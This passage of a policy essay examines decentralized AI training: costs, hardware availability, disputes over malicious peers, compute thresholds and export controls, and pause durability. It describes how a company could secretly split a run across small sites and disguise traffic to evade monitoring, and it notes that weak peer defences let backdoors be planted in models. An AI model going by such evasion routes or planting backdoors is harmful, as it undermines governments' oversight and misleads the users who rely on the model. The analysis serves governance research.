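The gap in ability is probably wider than the gap in operations. Covenant-72B came close to LLaMA-2-70B with 57% of the operations, perhaps helped by newer data. Frontier companies have improved their methods too, and Anthropic believes it gets more from each operation than its competitors do.

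### What slow links and small memories cost

*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, starts with bandwidth. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years if peers with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second sent every gradient in full.

Epoch AI calculates that compressing INTELLECT-1's 8-bit updates further, by sending only a quarter of the values in 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times as large and therefore about 64 times as much training computation. Sending updates while the next calculations run would increase that roughly fourfold. With both changes, a run like INTELLECT-1 would reach about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, although nobody has tested all the methods together at that size.

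Peers that train separately also waste some of their work, because their copies of the model drift apart. With DiLoCo, going from one peer to eight lowers quality about as much as dividing the computation by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 peers would need six times as many operations as a single data centre.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimated the cost of these losses. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He simulated a company secretly training a large model by dividing its hardware among many small sites. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 processors and an ordinary 100-megabit connection, and the run can last about two years.

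| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column allows for two losses. In the second design, the sites perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, but drift and compression reduce their value to 10²⁵. The model also has to fit into one site's memory, so it is smaller than ideal and trains on more text than it can use efficiently, which further reduces the value to 6.4 × 10²⁴. The losses grow quickly with size. The last design costs over 120 times as much as the second, but its result is worth only about three times as much computation.

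Bandwidth mainly affects the price. For the target of 10²⁵, the hardware would cost $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. At 100 megabits, spreading the hardware out costs about three times as much as putting it in one place.

Memory is a bigger limit on who can take part. A site in the second design has 2,304 GB of processor memory and costs about $900,000, so a university or a small company might own one, but a household would not. People with gaming cards would need pipeline parallelism, for which Rahman's estimates are least certain. Compressing activations loses a little quality at every boundary between stages, and under conservative assumptions an eight-stage pipeline would keep only 56% of the computation's value.

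Training text could also run out. By the formula above, Rahman's largest design would process about 235 trillion tokens, over 200 times as many as Covenant-72B did. He assumes the company never has to repeat text, which he acknowledges is generous.

Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, so his figures for thousands of sites are rough. He had one check at a larger scale, Covenant-72B, whose peers compressed their updates 146-fold with little loss of quality. He had originally assumed 16-fold compression.

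### Finding enough machines

Enough hardware exists to train capable models this way. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest data centres held about 300,000 each. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's total. But the owners of the rest would have to lend it, and most of them presumably bought it for something else.

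To estimate how much computing power volunteers might lend, Epoch AI looked at two older networks. Folding@home's volunteers could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at their peak rate. Bitcoin's participants own equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same sum could buy AI hardware capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that open and vetted networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that longer runs could bring the total increase to 50- to 5,000-fold.

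Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a close comparison for volunteer training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, caution that Folding@home's operations do not translate directly into training, which is a very different kind of work. Bitcoin's participants buy equipment because the network pays them. It can pay strangers safely because anyone can check their work almost instantly, whereas checking a gradient means calculating it again.

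Epoch AI also found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks can find enough hardware. It expects their rapid growth to last another three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Frontier runs would have grown almost 100-fold by then, so a 1,000-fold gap would have shrunk to about 20-fold.

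Published runs in 2026 have not kept up that pace. Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so 20-fold growth would have brought the largest runs to about 10²⁵ a year later. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both used less compute than the 2025 figure. Two runs are too few to show that growth has ended, but they are a reason not to rely on the earlier trend.

The network behind Covenant-72B also appears to have been slower than the 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second that Epoch AI estimated, which is about 1/300 of what a frontier data centre could deliver. In the finished run, the peers contributed about 17 updates of 11.8 million tokens each in every 21 minutes, which works out to 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. By that figure, the data centre is over 4,000 times as fast.

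Training Pluralis-8B took roughly 104 smaller machines 40 days. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 40,000 such machines for 40 days, or 4,400 for a year. Folding@home had 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, so a popular cause could attract enough volunteers. But they would be training a larger model, with more stages and probably more losses, and Pluralis supplied over half of the computing power in its own run.

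### Disagreement over the main obstacle

Companies that build open networks say the method already works. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* finds "no core technical blocker" to training by volunteers, and Covenant AI presented its 72-billion-parameter model as the work of "trustless peers". Both companies have a financial interest in this view, as does Jake Brukhman, whose investment firm CoinFund has backed Pluralis and Prime Intellect. His *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes open networks as a third competitor, alongside the United States and China, that is training "frontier-scale models" and catching up faster than either.

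Their runs show that strangers can train a useful model over the internet, but they provide little evidence about determined attackers. "Frontier-scale" exaggerates the size of a run that used at least 200 times less compute than 10²⁶ FLOP.

A more cautious view is that open training works only with trusted parties inside the network. Kryś and colleagues, who study AI policy, wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. The three open runs with detailed accounts still relied on a validator or the operator's own machines. A trusted party may be avoidable, since BTARD works without one in small experiments, but nobody has shown that it works for a large model on mixed hardware.

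Epoch AI, which does not run a volunteer training network, considers malicious peers a minor problem. It expects a shortage of computing power, rather than unreliable machines or problems of trust and coordination, to ultimately prevent training at scale. It cites SWARM to support its view on unreliable machines, but SWARM offers little support for its view on trust because it does not check activations.

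How serious the problem is depends on how much computation a sufficient defence takes. Scoring updates as Gauntlet does takes little. If that is enough, Epoch AI is probably right that hardware matters more. If peers instead have to recompute each other's work exactly, training may slow down about fivefold, as it did for OPEN-1B. That slowdown would raise the hardware cost of Rahman's second design from $31 million to roughly $160 million, before any extra loss from using more sites. Defending against malicious peers would then be one of the main reasons for the high cost.

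A consortium of known partners could avoid most of this expense. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities pool their spare processors through a central cloud server. The researchers, from six universities and two companies, tested the system by training models of up to about a billion weights across several university sites. Rahman estimates that 34 institutions could reach about 10²⁵ operations if each supplied a cluster worth $900,000 for two years.

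Universities are unlikely to sabotage a shared project, and their partners would know whom to blame if one did. They would still need protection against silent hardware faults and stolen accounts. Luo and colleagues list trust among the open problems, but they also want institutions to train on private data, which rules out recomputation checks and makes robust averaging less reliable. The consortium would therefore have to depend mainly on choosing its members well.

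*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for processors that enforce international agreements, says it is "unlikely to ever be feasible" to train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers, where power is relative to the best models of the time. By that measure, the estimates above support its conclusion for the next few years, but they don't support extending it indefinitely.

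### Thresholds and export controls

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two developments that policymakers often confuse. In what they call *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites. In *decentralised* training, a community supplies the computers and no central organisation coordinates them. Large companies are interested in distributed training because a single site may not get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Governments could still easily find sites that large, and the company would not need to defend itself against strangers.

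Several laws and proposals regulate models by the number of operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10²⁵, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 10²⁶. A stricter proposal from 2025 would ban training above 10²⁴ worldwide and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are well below both legal thresholds but would fall in the monitored range.

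A company could try to evade such rules by splitting one training run into smaller ones at different cloud providers. Kryś and colleagues call this *compute structuring*, and methods like DiLoCo make it easier because the parts rarely need to communicate. Rahman found that sites could reach 10²⁵ operations with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic each, and that they could disguise this traffic as ordinary internet use, so he considers traffic monitoring ineffective.

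An open run is hard to keep secret, however, because it has to advertise for participants and, in the case of Covenant-72B, each peer holds the whole model. Governments may still find it hard to stop, since the participants may live in many countries. If no operator controls the run, there may also be nobody a court can order to shut it down, which Kryś and colleagues call the "no off-switch" problem. Today's open runs can still be stopped, because each depends on a known company, a validator or a cloud storage provider.

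The thresholds are also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training operations when the EU drafted its law, but developers now rely much more on later stages. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports, from Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Volunteers could likewise add reinforcement learning to a strong public model, as INTELLECT-2 did, using far less computation than pretraining needs.

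Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), although the company expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Sacks objects that the cost of complying would fall on smaller developers and help the richest ones. Covenant-72B's training compute would still be about one-twentieth of the proposed threshold, but a consortium on the scale of Rahman's second design would exceed it.

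Export controls on processors remain useful in most of these scenarios. Low-communication training lets people use scattered hardware, but Kryś and colleagues stress that it does not reduce the amount they need. Rahman estimates that it increases the amount, so a country with few advanced processors would find it harder to train a frontier model this way than in one data centre.

Rahman recommends keeping a register of processors, with a way to verify their location. He would also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of processor memory, even if its computing power is low. This would raise the cost of evading a limit of 10²⁵ by about half and require about five times as many sites, giving inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to discover the run. These measures would work better against a secret project than against a run on household computers, because household computers would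 fall below any practical limit for registration.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a more sceptical argument by Mueller, who holds that AI computing is "just distributed computing". He argues that governments could control it only by controlling distributed computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best. At present, scattered machines can't match large data centres, so governments can still oversee the most capable models by overseeing a small number of large sites. Mueller's objection would be strong if scattered machines could match those sites.

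### How long a pause could last

A pause in AI development is harder to maintain if training powerful models takes less computation. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN argues that Kaplan's figures are bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A proposal called Plan A would make improvements in training methods public, on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user concludes that secret projects would be easier than the proposal's designers thought, so a pause could not last as long.

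Vladimir Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much computation dangerous abilities require. As an informed outsider, he guesses that a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations to train with the latest methods, which would be more than any open run has used so far.

Better methods could let open networks train capable models even if the networks never grow. Rahman cites an estimate that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run of Covenant-72B's size could match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs in about five years. This assumes that improvements continue, that developers publish them and that they work over slow connections. A pause would lengthen this period if it also slowed research, but could shorten it if developers published every improvement.

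### The case for wider access

Supporters of open training see the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger in itself. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but they describe several possible benefits. Collectively owned models could protect individuals and countries from losing economic and political power. Hospitals, companies or governments could contribute to a model without giving its developer their data, which could stay in the country where they collected it.

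Luo and colleagues add that outsiders cannot properly examine models that companies build privately. A run like Covenant-72B is easier to examine because its participants can see the weights and each other's updates throughout training. Epoch AI expects that open networks could produce larger freely available models, even if these remain behind the frontier.

Many of these benefits do not require a frontier model. A Bengali model like sahajBERT can be valuable to its users without competing with Claude. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026) draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives to the large companies. It finds that frontier training and chip manufacturing remain concentrated but useful alternatives exist everywhere else.

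Kryś and colleagues suggest weighing these benefits against the risk an open run adds beyond what people can already do. By that test, Covenant-72B adds very little risk, because anyone could already download models at least as capable. That could change if an open network produced a model better than the best free ones, or if companies stopped releasing free models.

### Could weak security act as a safeguard?

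People worried about uncontrolled AI might welcome the weakness of current defences against malicious peers, because if strangers cannot safely train a frontier model together, dangerous models will come only from organisations that governments can identify. A government might also join a banned training run with its own machines and send false updates to ruin it.

Weak defences against malicious peers would be an unreliable safeguard, because the projects that governments would most want to stop could avoid relying on strangers. In Rahman's scenario, one company owns every site and so has no need for Byzantine tolerance. A small group of trusted partners would need little. Weak defences mainly hinder people who recruit in public, such as volunteers and researchers, who are also the easiest for governments to contact and regulate.

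Weak defences may also let a run finish but make the resulting model more dangerous. Disruption might end training, but people may download and use a model with a backdoor. The experiments on poisoned data and single pipeline stages suggest that planting a backdoor can take far fewer resources than training the model. A government that relied on poor security to prevent open training could therefore end up with widely used models that a criminal or a hostile state had altered.

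Better defences can also make a run harder to govern, depending on their design. Defences such as SENTINEL's verifiers or Pluralis's admission server make a run safer by giving more control to an operator, whom a government can hold responsible. A protocol that let strangers reliably check each other at large scale would protect the model equally well without an operator, but it would also remove the most obvious way to shut the run down.
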